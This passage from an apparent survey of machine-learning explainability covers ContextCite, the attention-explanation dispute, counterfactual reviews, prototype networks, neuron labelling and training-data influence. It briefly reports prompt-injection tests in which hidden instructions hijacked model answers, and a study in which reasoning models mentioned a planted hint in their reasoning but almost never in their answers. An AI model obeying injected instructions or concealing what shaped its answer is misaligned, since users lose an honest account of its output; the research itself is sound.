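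Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 copies, it matched or beat gradients, attention weights, similarity between each sentence and the statement, and leaving out one sentence at a time. They also hid malicious instructions in documents to take over the model's answer. ContextCite ranked these instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

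ContextCite's scores identify text that caused the model to write a statement, whereas an ordinary citation identifies text that supports it. If the statement is based on a sentence but misinterprets it, that sentence should score highly even though it doesn't support the statement. A sentence that states a fact may score near zero if the model could already produce that fact from its training.

The linear surrogate can understate the importance of sentences that repeat the same information. Suppose five sentences contain the answer and any one is enough. A given sentence matters only in the one copy in 16 that lacks the other four. The surrogate therefore gives each sentence about a sixteenth of the effect of removing all five, and LASSO may reduce even that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few copies to check how well the surrogate predicts them.

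Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of others. If a document says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Statements in the answer also depend on one another. After "He was born in 1990", a model can write "He is 34 years old" without using the document, so the second statement may have no source by this measure. The surrogate predicted the effects of deletions less well when the units were single words, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

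ContextCite needs 32 extra runs of the model per answer, although the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the answer. Attention weights need no extra runs, which is one reason people keep trying to use them as explanations.

### The dispute over attention

At each position in a text, an attention head gives the available tokens weights that add up to 1 and uses these weights to average the tokens' internal representations. A chart of the weights looks much like an attribution.

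In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. They mostly used models with a single attention layer after a recurrent network, which processes words in order and carries information from each word to the next. They argued that if attention weights explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

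Neither held consistently. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving out one word. Those two measures agreed more closely with each other than with attention. In one negative review, the attention was mainly on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that focused on "was" instead and left the model's score at 0.01.

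The recurrent network may explain much of this, because its representation of "was" can already contain information about "waste" and other nearby words before the attention layer combines the representations. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each review, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. A 179-word film review gives 179 representations to combine into one score, so, unsurprisingly,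 many combinations lead to the same result.

They then checked whether the models needed attention. On one set of news articles, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights in such a model can't reveal much. On hospital records of diabetes patients, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did help.

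For another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that processes each word without its neighbours, and fixed how much weight it gave to each. They compared several sets of weights, including "adversarial" ones from a model they had trained to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. The F1 scores were:

| Weights in the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
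|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped on all four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights did much worse on three tasks but just as well on anaemia. However, the table shows only that attention picks out words that are useful for predicting the label, not whether the original model's output depended on those words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants to measure that dependence should prefer attention to methods designed for the purpose.

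### Attention in 2025 and 2026

Current language models have hundreds or thousands of attention heads in many layers, which makes it harder to justify a simple reading of the attention weights. Averaging the weights over all heads gives unreliable results. In the ContextCite tests, average attention performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Some individual heads are more informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked a model for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head concentrated on the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others concentrated on seemingly unrelated text. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

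score of a passage = Σ θₕ × (attention that head h gives to the passage)

The sum runs over all heads in all layers. To find θ, AT2 deletes random passages from a set of training examples and chooses the coefficients whose scores best predict the effects of the deletions. It does this once per model, after which explaining a new answer takes little more than reading the attention weights. AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every answer, with a fraction of the computation.

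This partly settles the dispute. Attention contains information about what a model relies on, but finding which heads carry it requires deletions. AT2's coefficients come from past examples, so it could mislead when the model produces an answer in an unusual way.

Other recent papers take a similar view of attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention charts as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by changing the heads. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention as a partial explanation of a model's predictions about which laws are relevant to a case, but it checks the explanation by removing the sentences with the most attention. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that multiplies each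 attention weight by its gradient, so that a large weight counts only if changing it would affect the output.

Dangal and Shakya directly increased the attention that four small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model keep track of context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% in the models for which they report the change. Predictions did not improve consistently. Two models showed no effect, one seemed to get worse, and the results for the fourth roughly cancelled out. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than driving it. Their evidence is limited because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, but looked for better predictions at distances of 40 to 90. They also changed all attention heads equally, which could hide the effect of a few important ones.

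### Comparing texts that differ in one concept

A restaurant review can be friendly in tone, critical of the food or silent about the service without any single word being responsible. To explain how such a concept affects a model, researchers compare texts that differ in that concept alone:

effect = f(review with the concept changed) − f(original review)

Comparing real reviews gives a distorted answer, as it did with the wolf photographs, because good food and good service tend to go together. Suppose a model predicts 2 stars, plus 2 if the food is good and 0.5 if the service is good. Suppose also that 80% of reviews that praise the service praise the food, compared with 20% of reviews that criticise the service. The average prediction is then 4.1 stars for reviews that praise the service and 2.4 for those that criticise it. The difference of 1.7 makes service look more than three times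 as important to the model as it is. Comparing only reviews that agree about the food gives the correct difference of 0.5.

*CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) introduced a dataset for measuring such effects. Starting from 2,299 real restaurant reviews, paid workers wrote versions in which only the food, service, ambiance or noise changed. An invented example in the paper changes "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to make the waiter friendly. The full dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each one for every aspect and for its overall rating, so researchers can check whether a rewrite changed more than it should have.

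Researchers can run a model on both versions in each pair and see the actual effect of the change. Abraham and colleagues used these pairs to test several established methods that estimate concept effects without access to the rewritten review. Most could not beat the simple approach of finding another real review with the desired combination of aspects and comparing the model's outputs.

Gat and colleagues used the same dataset for the comparison of rewriting and matching described earlier. The table shows the average error of the estimated effects, where 0 would be perfect, using either one comparison text or the average over ten:

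| Comparison text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random real review with the new value of the concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Real review with similar wording and meaning | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Real review with the same aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Real review chosen by their trained matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewrite by a small model trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |

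Choosing a comparison review by general similarity is not much better than choosing one at random, presumably because two reviews can sound alike and still disagree about the food. The trained matching model does better because it learned from ChatGPT's rewrites which differences to ignore. But using ten random reviews works almost as well as using one carefully chosen match (0.54 against 0.52), so the peculiarities of individual reviews cause much of the error.

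Even a good match differs from the original text in many ways. As a match for the lobster review, Gat and colleagues give a real review that praises the atmosphere, the pizza and the service. It has the right aspects, but the dish, wording and style are all different. When they added the human rewrites to the candidates, the matching model's error fell to 0.09. The method can therefore pick out a good comparison when there is one, but real collections seldom contain one.

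Rewriting therefore gives more accurate estimates when a language model can do it reliably and cheaply enough. Matching is still useful when there are too many texts to rewrite, or when privacy rules prevent sending them to an outside service.

### Explanations that the model writes itself

Anyone can ask a chatbot to explain its answer. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can sometimes read these. Both the explanations and the steps are outputs of the model, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they accurately describe how it reached the answer.

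A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and checks whether the model acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with reasoning models from several developers. In three of them, the reasoning and the final answer differed enormously:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
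| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A user who saw only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint. The percentages are rough because they come from a keyword search, which could, for example, count a model as acknowledging a hint that it mentioned only to reject.

More careful judgements of faithfulness are still uncertain. *Lie to Me* used two automated methods to judge whether models' reasoning was faithful. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7% with a method based on a Claude Sonnet model, and 82.6% with one that combined text patterns with a different language model. For hints that encourage the model to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving breaking rules, but the size of any such difference depends heavily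 on who or what judges the reasoning.

Hint experiments also test only the influences that researchers planted. A model that reliably mentions a hint may still leave out of its explanation a habit it learned in training that nobody thought to test.

Deleting parts of the written reasoning can also show whether the final answer depends on them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used AT2 in this way, treating parts of the reasoning as passages and scoring their effect on the answer. If removing a calculation makes the answer much less likely, the model was using the calculation as it wrote the answer. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the reasoning often repeats its conclusion near the end, and the model may be able to produce the answer from that sentence without the calculation. Neither result shows whether the calculation accurately described how the model reached its conclusion.

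### A model that knows what a missing word looks like

Most language models see few texts with random gaps during training, so their responses to such texts may be poor evidence of their normal behaviour. The company Guide Labs tried to solve this by changing the training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

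Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Its training process replaces a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from 0% to 100%, with a mask token and trains the model to restore them, so masked text is an ordinary input for this model. To score the tokens in a prompt, Madsen and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the word vectors, following a path from the mask token's vector, which serves as the baseline, to the real token's vector.

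Using the mask token as the baseline improves on a row of zeros or an arbitrary replacement. Madsen and colleagues say that the model's training covered the states along the path, but training presents either a real token or the mask, while Integrated Gradients also uses vectors partway between them. Running the model once with the token and once with the mask would avoid those mixtures, but would require a separate run for every token.

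The mask also marks a word as unknown rather than absent. Training makes the model good at guessing hidden words from their surroundings. If the rest of the prompt makes the word easy to guess, masking it may change the output very little, even if the model uses the word whenever it is visible. Similarly, in conditional filling-in for tables, correlated columns can stand in for a missing one.

Steerling-8B also explains its outputs through concepts. Just before the model scores possible output tokens, it breaks its internal state into contributions from a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, a set of unlabelled ones and a remainder. The contributions add up exactly to a token's score, but a concept's label can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

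They require that, for an explanation to be faithful, the model's training must have covered the kind of alteration involved and the scores must predict its effect. Masking largely meets the first condition for input tokens. But their four measures of interpretability all concern the concepts, such as how well the model detects them and how much of the output passes through them. None tests whether masking the highest-scoring tokens has the predicted effect.

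The added structure seems to reduce performance only slightly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Steerling-8B can retrieve training texts similar to its output, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those texts influenced the output.

### Text, images and tables together

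Many decisions use several kinds of data. A lender may have a form and a covering letter, and a hospital may have a scan, a table of test results and a doctor's notes. Each kind of data needs its own way of removing units, and software that treats them all alike causes problems.

Burton and Al Moubayed (2023), in *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*, describe problems with using SHAP on table data written as text. In their example, a model received a film's details as a sentence-like string that included a running time of 98 minutes. The standard text version of SHAP split the number into tokens and masked one of them along with its neighbours, which changed the running time to 8 minutes. It also gave scores to punctuation that appeared in every input. Their software instead masks words in the text and replaces whole table entries with values from other rows before combining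 both into the string.

The tests covered nine datasets and several ways of combining text and tables. The two versions of SHAP remove features in different ways. For models that convert everything to text, their feature rankings had an average rank correlation of only 0.46, even though the model and the input were the same. Changing the underlying language model had less effect, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.75.

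The system's design also made a difference. Models that convert everything to text relied relatively more on the text than on the table. Their feature rankings had a correlation of 0.25 with those of a system that uses separate models and trains another to combine their predictions.

Some designs are easy to explain one input at a time. If a system takes a fixed weighted average of a text model's score and a table model's score, the two parts can't affect each other, and separate explanations lose nothing. In other systems the meaning of one input depends on another. Suppose a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from an X-ray and a doctor's notes:

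| X-ray | Notes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 |
| No | No | 0.2 |

Either input alone raises the score by 0.1, but both together raise it by 0.7. The remaining 0.5 is the interaction:

0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

Shapley values would give each input 0.35. They would give the same scores if each input added 0.35 regardless of the other, so the scores don't show that the model needs the inputs together. A heatmap of the X-ray beside a list of highlighted words doesn't show this either.

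In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that researchers should stop explaining each input of a multimodal model separately. In one of his examples, a speaker says positive words in a sarcastic tone, and highlighting those words doesn't explain the model's negative prediction. In another, a medical model ignores the X-ray and relies on a phrase in the notes, but a heatmap of the lungs suggests that it used both. These examples are illustrations rather than experimental results, but deleting or replacing one input could expose the errors they describe. If replacing the X-ray with another patient's leaves the score unchanged, the heatmap is not evidence that the model used the original.

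Agarwal proposes measuring how the explanation of one input changes when another is missing. Common practice differs from this. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed 55 publications, most of them from 2020 to early 2024, and found that explanations most commonly relied on attention, which often failed to capture interactions between inputs. They also found little consistency in how researchers evaluated the explanations.

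Measuring interactions between whole inputs takes little computation. A model that uses a scan, a table and a set of notes has only eight combinations of present and missing inputs, and running it on all eight gives the effect of each input, each pair and all three together. Smaller units require far more computation, since 20 image regions, 20 columns and 20 sentences already form 8,000 possible trios with one unit of each kind.

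## Explaining a prediction by showing similar examples

Most of the methods described so far score the parts of an input. A similarity-based explanation instead shows the examples most similar to the whole input. For instance, a bank might show a refused loan application next to the five past applications most like it, four of which led to defaults.

### How retrieval works

Producing such an explanation takes four steps:

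1. Choose a representation, which turns each example into a list of numbers.
2. Choose a measure of how similar two lists are.
3. Compare the input with every training example and keep the most similar ones.
4. Show them with their labels.

The simplest representation is the raw input. Two photographs then count as similar if they have similar colours in the same places, so a dog on a lawn may be closer to a sheep on a lawn than to the same dog indoors. For text, a raw comparison might count shared words, which would make "the ending is bad" and "the ending is not bad" very similar, although they express opposite opinions.

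In a table, the units of the columns affect which past examples count as similar. Suppose an applicant earns £20,000 and has missed three payments. Past applicant A earned £20,500 and missed none, while B earned £22,000 and missed three. In raw numbers, A is about 500 away and B is 2,000 away, because the differences in pounds are much larger than the differences in missed payments. If we first divide each column by its typical spread, say £10,000 and one payment, A is 3.0 away and B only 0.2. Columns such as occupation have no natural distances, so someone has to decide what difference in salary counts the same as the difference between a nurse and a plumber.

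A second option is to compare examples using the model's internal representation, such as the values in its last layer before the output. Training has shaped these values to separate the classes, so two pictures of dogs can be close even if they share no colours, and two reviews can be close even if they share no words. For tables, the model's weighting of the columns replaces the one chosen by hand. The drawback is that a person can no longer see what makes two examples similar.

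The third option uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient of the loss shows how training on that example would change each of the model's parameters. Two examples count as similar if training on either would change the parameters in the same direction. A new input has no known label, so the calculation uses the label the model predicts.

### The measure can decide the answer

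Common measures are the distance between two lists a and b, their dot product a·b = Σaᵢbᵢ, and their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both lists. For the input (1, 0) and two training examples, they give:

| Training example | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 10 | 0.71 | 13.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The dot product ranks (10, 10) first because it is much longer, even though it points in a rather different direction. Cosine similarity ignores length and ranks (0.9, 0.1) first, as distance does. The dot product would also rank (10, 10) first for the very different input (0, 1). A single long example can therefore become the "explanation" of many unrelated predictions.

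### Three tests of similarity measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, proposed three minimal requirements:

- **Model randomisation:** the ranking of training examples should change if an untrained model replaces the trained one. Otherwise the explanation has little to do with the model.
- **Identical class:** the most similar training example should belong to the class that the model predicted.
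- **Identical subclass:** if a class has hidden subclasses, the most similar example should come from the right one. The researchers randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether a cat still retrieved a cat.

The experiments used two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets, with both simple and deep models. The last two columns show the average share of inputs that passed.

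| Representation | Measure | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Distance | Failed | 62% | 64% |
| Raw input | Cosine | Failed | 67% | 62% |
| Raw input | Dot product | Failed | 34% | 35% |
| Last hidden layer | Distance | Passed | 88% | 63% |
| Last hidden layer | Cosine | Passed | 89% | 64% |
| Last hidden layer | Dot product | Failed | 58% | 28% |
| All hidden layers | Distance | Failed | 85% | 69% |
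| All hidden layers | Cosine | Failed | 87% | 74% |
| All hidden layers | Dot product | Failed | 63% | 49% |
| Loss gradient | Cosine | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |
| Loss gradient | Dot product | Passed | 70% | 40% |
| Adjusted gradient | Cosine (relative influence) | Passed | 78% | 66% |
| Adjusted gradient | Dot product (influence function) | Passed | 37% | 31% |

The adjusted gradients account for the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Dot products did worse than cosines with every representation. Hanawa and colleagues found that the gradient-based dot products repeatedly selected the few training examples with extremely long gradients, whatever the input.

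They recommend the cosine of loss gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. However, its near-perfect score on the class test comes partly from how the measure is defined. For a simple linear classifier, this cosine equals the cosine between the two inputs multiplied by the cosine between the two errors, where an error is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer.

Suppose a model gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". If we take "cat" as the correct label, the error is (0.8 − 1, 0.2 − 0) = (−0.2, 0.2). A training photograph with probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" has an error of (−0.4, 0.4) if its label is "cat" and (0.6, −0.6) if its label is "dog". The cosine between its error and the new photograph's error is 1 if the label is "cat" and −1 if it is "dog". Unlike the hidden-layer measures, this measure depends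 on the training photograph's label.

The subclass test is a fairer comparison because the labels don't reveal the subclass. The gradient cosine scored 75% on this test and the cosine of all hidden layers scored 74%, but both scores varied widely between experiments. The cosine of all hidden layers did worse on the randomisation test. Its rankings for trained and untrained models had a correlation above 0.7 on handwritten digits and on a table about vehicles.

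### A few examples that turn up everywhere

In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) compared which examples were returned most often by four methods that search for important training examples, including influence functions and relative influence. For a classifier of dogs and fish, most of the methods most often returned ambiguous images that even a person would find hard to classify. The model still had a high loss on these images after training. High-loss examples tend to have long gradients because their errors are large, which fits what Hanawa and colleagues saw.

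Relative influence was designed to suppress such examples. With ten examples per explanation, the explanations of two random inputs overlapped by 6%, compared with 16% for influence functions. The examples also resembled the input more closely, with a similarity of 0.68 compared with 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But suppressing high-loss examples can also remove useful ones. Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a set of text messages, such as labelling every French message as spam, and confirmed that the model had learned them. For a message covered by a rule, a good explanation should return other messages that the rule covers. Of the examples that influence functions returned, 82% were covered by the rule, compared with only 30% for relative influence. Messages that follow or break an odd rule tend to have a high loss, so relative influence discarded examples that explained the prediction.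 The cosine of loss gradients also cancels the length of the gradient and may have the same weakness, but this study did not test it.

### What neighbours can and cannot show

Neighbours help a reader spot three kinds of problem. If even the nearest example is far away, the input is unusual, and the reader should trust the model's score less. The reader needs to see the distance to judge this, because some example is always nearest, however far away. If one of several nearly identical reviews has a different label from the rest, that label may be wrong. And if some of an X-ray's neighbours show pneumonia and others show healthy lungs, the model has trouble telling the two apart on X-rays like this one.

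The last two uses need a measure that can return examples from other classes, but the cosine of loss gradients almost always returns examples of the class the model predicted. The examples therefore look just as reassuring when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. The measure would not match a mislabelled photograph of a cat with other cats, because the wrong label changes its gradient. Measures score well on the class test by returning examples that look convincing, which can make them worse at revealing mistakes.

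Similar training examples cannot show which shared property mattered to the prediction, such as the snow or the muzzle in the wolf photographs. They also cannot show that the model used those examples. An ordinary network doesn't retrieve training examples when it makes a prediction, and a separate search finds the similar ones afterwards.

### Wrapper boxes

One way to close this last gap is to predict from the neighbours themselves. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease) trains a language model on a task as usual, then replaces its final step with a simpler classifier that uses the model's internal representation from just before that step. The classifier can, for example, take a vote among the k nearest training examples. These examples are then the actual reason for the prediction. Other versions use a decision tree, where the training examples in the same leaf vote, or a small number of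 clusters.

These explanations are faithful to the wrapper but not to the original network, which may give a different answer. Anyone who wants such explanations for a network already in use would have to replace it with the wrapper.

The loss of accuracy is usually small. For DeBERTa, the strongest of the three main language models tested, voting by neighbours changed accuracy from 82.8% to 83.7% on toxic statements, and from 91.8% to 91.0% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the kinds of error also changed. The original network caught 73.9% of the toxic statements, the neighbours 68.3% and the decision tree 62.1%. Fewer harmless statements were flagged, but a moderator might not accept missing more toxic ones in exchange.

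Showing every example that contributed to the prediction can also overwhelm a reader, and showing only some can mislead. Suppose the five nearest statements, from closest to farthest, are labelled harmless, harmless, toxic, toxic and toxic. The prediction is "toxic", but showing only the two closest examples would suggest the opposite. Su and colleagues propose showing the nearest examples whose majority label matches the prediction. This avoids confusion but can hide that the closest examples had a different label. The problem is much larger with the cluster version, since one cluster can contain thousands of examples.

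Wrapper boxes show that the neighbours were used to make the prediction, but not why they were close to the input. A neural network still produces the representation, and it may place two statements close together because they have similar topics, lengths or insults.

### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the comparison into an image classifier and made it more specific. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, much as a birdwatcher might recognise a species by its head and wings. It classifies a bird as follows:

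1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell.
2. The network compares every cell with a set of prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

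If d is the distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of about 3.9, and one of 0.3 gives about 1.5. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a prototype head with a similarity of 6.5, and its wing matched a prototype wing with 4.4.

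Prototypes start as lists of numbers that need not match any real patch. Training pulls patches towards prototypes of their own species and away from the others. The procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that it can be shown as an image. A final stage adjusts the weights and pushes those that connect a prototype to other species towards zero, which discourages reasoning of the form "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

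On cropped photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above that of the corresponding ordinary network to 3.5 points below, depending on the network it was built on. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, close to that of the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes to read. In a comparison in *ProtoSolo* (2025), most later designs scored 82% to 84% on the same birds.

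These figures may be slightly too high. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that accuracy on the test photographs influenced training in the original code, and that the published code for several successors also lacked a separate set of photographs for guiding training.

### Does the prototype match what people see?

ProtoPNet uses its similarity scores to calculate the prediction, so the scores are faithful. A reader's interpretation of them, such as "the heads look alike", may not be, because the network compares lists of numbers rather than the pictures the reader sees. Each cell's numbers can also depend on pixels outside the patch shown to the reader.

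Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated the gap in two experiments, which showed that specially crafted noise and faint JPEG compression artefacts could each distort ProtoPNet's comparisons. A successor had a similar fault, and its paper, *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), reports prototypes that matched parts with a different meaning. The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) describes a bird that scored 0.960 to 0.993 for similarity to prototypes that may look quite unlike it to a person, and calls the problem unresolved.

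Some newer prototypes are easier to recognise. For *Tell me why* (2025), which builds on a large pretrained image model, people sorted 50 samples for each of 77 prototypes into categories such as "breast" or "beak". On average, 86% of a prototype's samples fell into its most common category. One prototype responded to writing in the picture, such as a photographer's signature, which could be a shortcut. As with heatmaps, knowing which part of the image a prototype responds to doesn't show whether it responds to that part's colour, texture or shape.

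A more accurate model can also have less recognisable prototypes. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), a study of heart traces, human raters preferred prototypes learned without labels to those learned with labels, although the version without labels predicted slightly less well. Training for accuracy may favour patterns that separate the classes over patterns an expert would call typical.

### Labelling a neuron by its top inputs

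Researchers use the same kind of inference to study the neurons inside a model. A neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input. To find out what a neuron represents, researchers collect the inputs with the highest activations and look for what they have in common. If the top ten photographs all show dogs, they call the neuron a dog neuron.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can go wrong. They ran BERT, an influential early language model, on 624,712 sentences from four collections. In a collection from a question-and-answer site, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In a collection of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.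 Each list would have suggested a clear label for the neuron that was wrong for the other collections.

The researchers examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the collections. They also tried random directions, arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons that nobody would expect to have a meaning. Pairs of annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions and 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing list is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

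Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion:

- Each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, so its most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region of BERT's internal space.
- Sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things. Any small group from one region will seem to have a theme.
- People see patterns too readily. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per list and another found 1.6.

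Unusual examples were overrepresented here too. The 1% of question-site sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top lists, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. The illusion persisted without these outliers.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. But lists of top examples are a poor way to find such directions, because each sentence involves many concepts.

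### What researchers have found since

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly also account for little of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured the effect on 50,000 photographs. On average, the 15 photographs with the highest activations accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect, and the top tenth for 31%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals, which someone looking only at its top photographs would have missed.

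Language models now write most labels. One model reads the inputs that activate a neuron most and writes a label, and a model then uses the label to predict the neuron's activations on other text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model and that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the texts that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the texts they responded to fitted the labels. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

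The high scores came from an easy test, which used five top excerpts and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001", the test will probably miss the mistake, because a random excerpt will hardly ever contain "2001". Huang and colleagues also replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different input, to see whether the model's answer changed as the label implied. They found little or no such effect.

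Many researchers have since moved from neurons to features, which they extract with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few active features from a large set, and researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning. Labelling has also improved. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives the labelling model examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the highest ones.

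Recent checks still find serious problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three experts to assess 16,384 features of the language model Gemma 2 9B. By their estimates, 45% to 51% had good labels, and most of the rest responded to texts with no visible pattern. These estimates are rough because each expert made final classifications by hand for only about 100 features, and software extended the judgements to the others, often inaccurately. In a smaller set that the researchers checked more carefully, a procedure based on automatic scores classified 58% of the patternless features as well-explained.

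The scores also depend on which examples happen to be drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) drew new random examples from the same text and rescored the same features. With three of four scoring methods, the ten best features from one draw matched the ten best from another about as often as expected by chance. Average scores stayed fairly stable, which hid the changes in which features ranked highest.

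Even an accurate label may not distinguish a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that 82.1% of 722 features labelled by experts shared their label with at least one other feature, and that 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Some repetition is expected, because the features came from many layers of two models and often concerned grammar. McCann also cites work in which features from models with random parameters scored about as well as features from trained models, much as random directions in BERT had seemed meaningful.

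Some labels are good enough for people to predict how a neuron will respond. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used the labels of 30 neurons to predict whether each would respond to a given passage, and their averaged answers were right 27 times. The neurons came from the 60 with the highest scores, so the result may not hold for typical labels.

Changing the model may help more than improving the labels. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only some neurons can be active at a time. A second model wrote labels for the neurons, then used them to tell texts that activated a neuron from texts that did not. Its accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. The test used only 100 neurons and did not measure whether the labelled neurons affected the output.

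## Finding out whether similar examples caused the output

Training examples that resemble an input may not have influenced the model's output for that input. An example's influence is the change in the output when someone removes it from the training data and retrains the model.

### Ten copies of one review

Suppose that ten near-identical copies of one positive review are the only training texts that contain the word "peerless". A model's score for a new review depends on w, the coefficient it learns for that word. Each copy pulls w towards 1, and a penalty on large coefficients pulls it towards 0. Training minimises

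½ × 10(w − 1)² + ½w²

which gives w = 10/11, or about 0.909. With k copies, the result is k/(k + 1):

| Copies in the training data | w | Change if one copy goes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | −0.009 |
| 2 | 0.667 | −0.167 |
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.500 |

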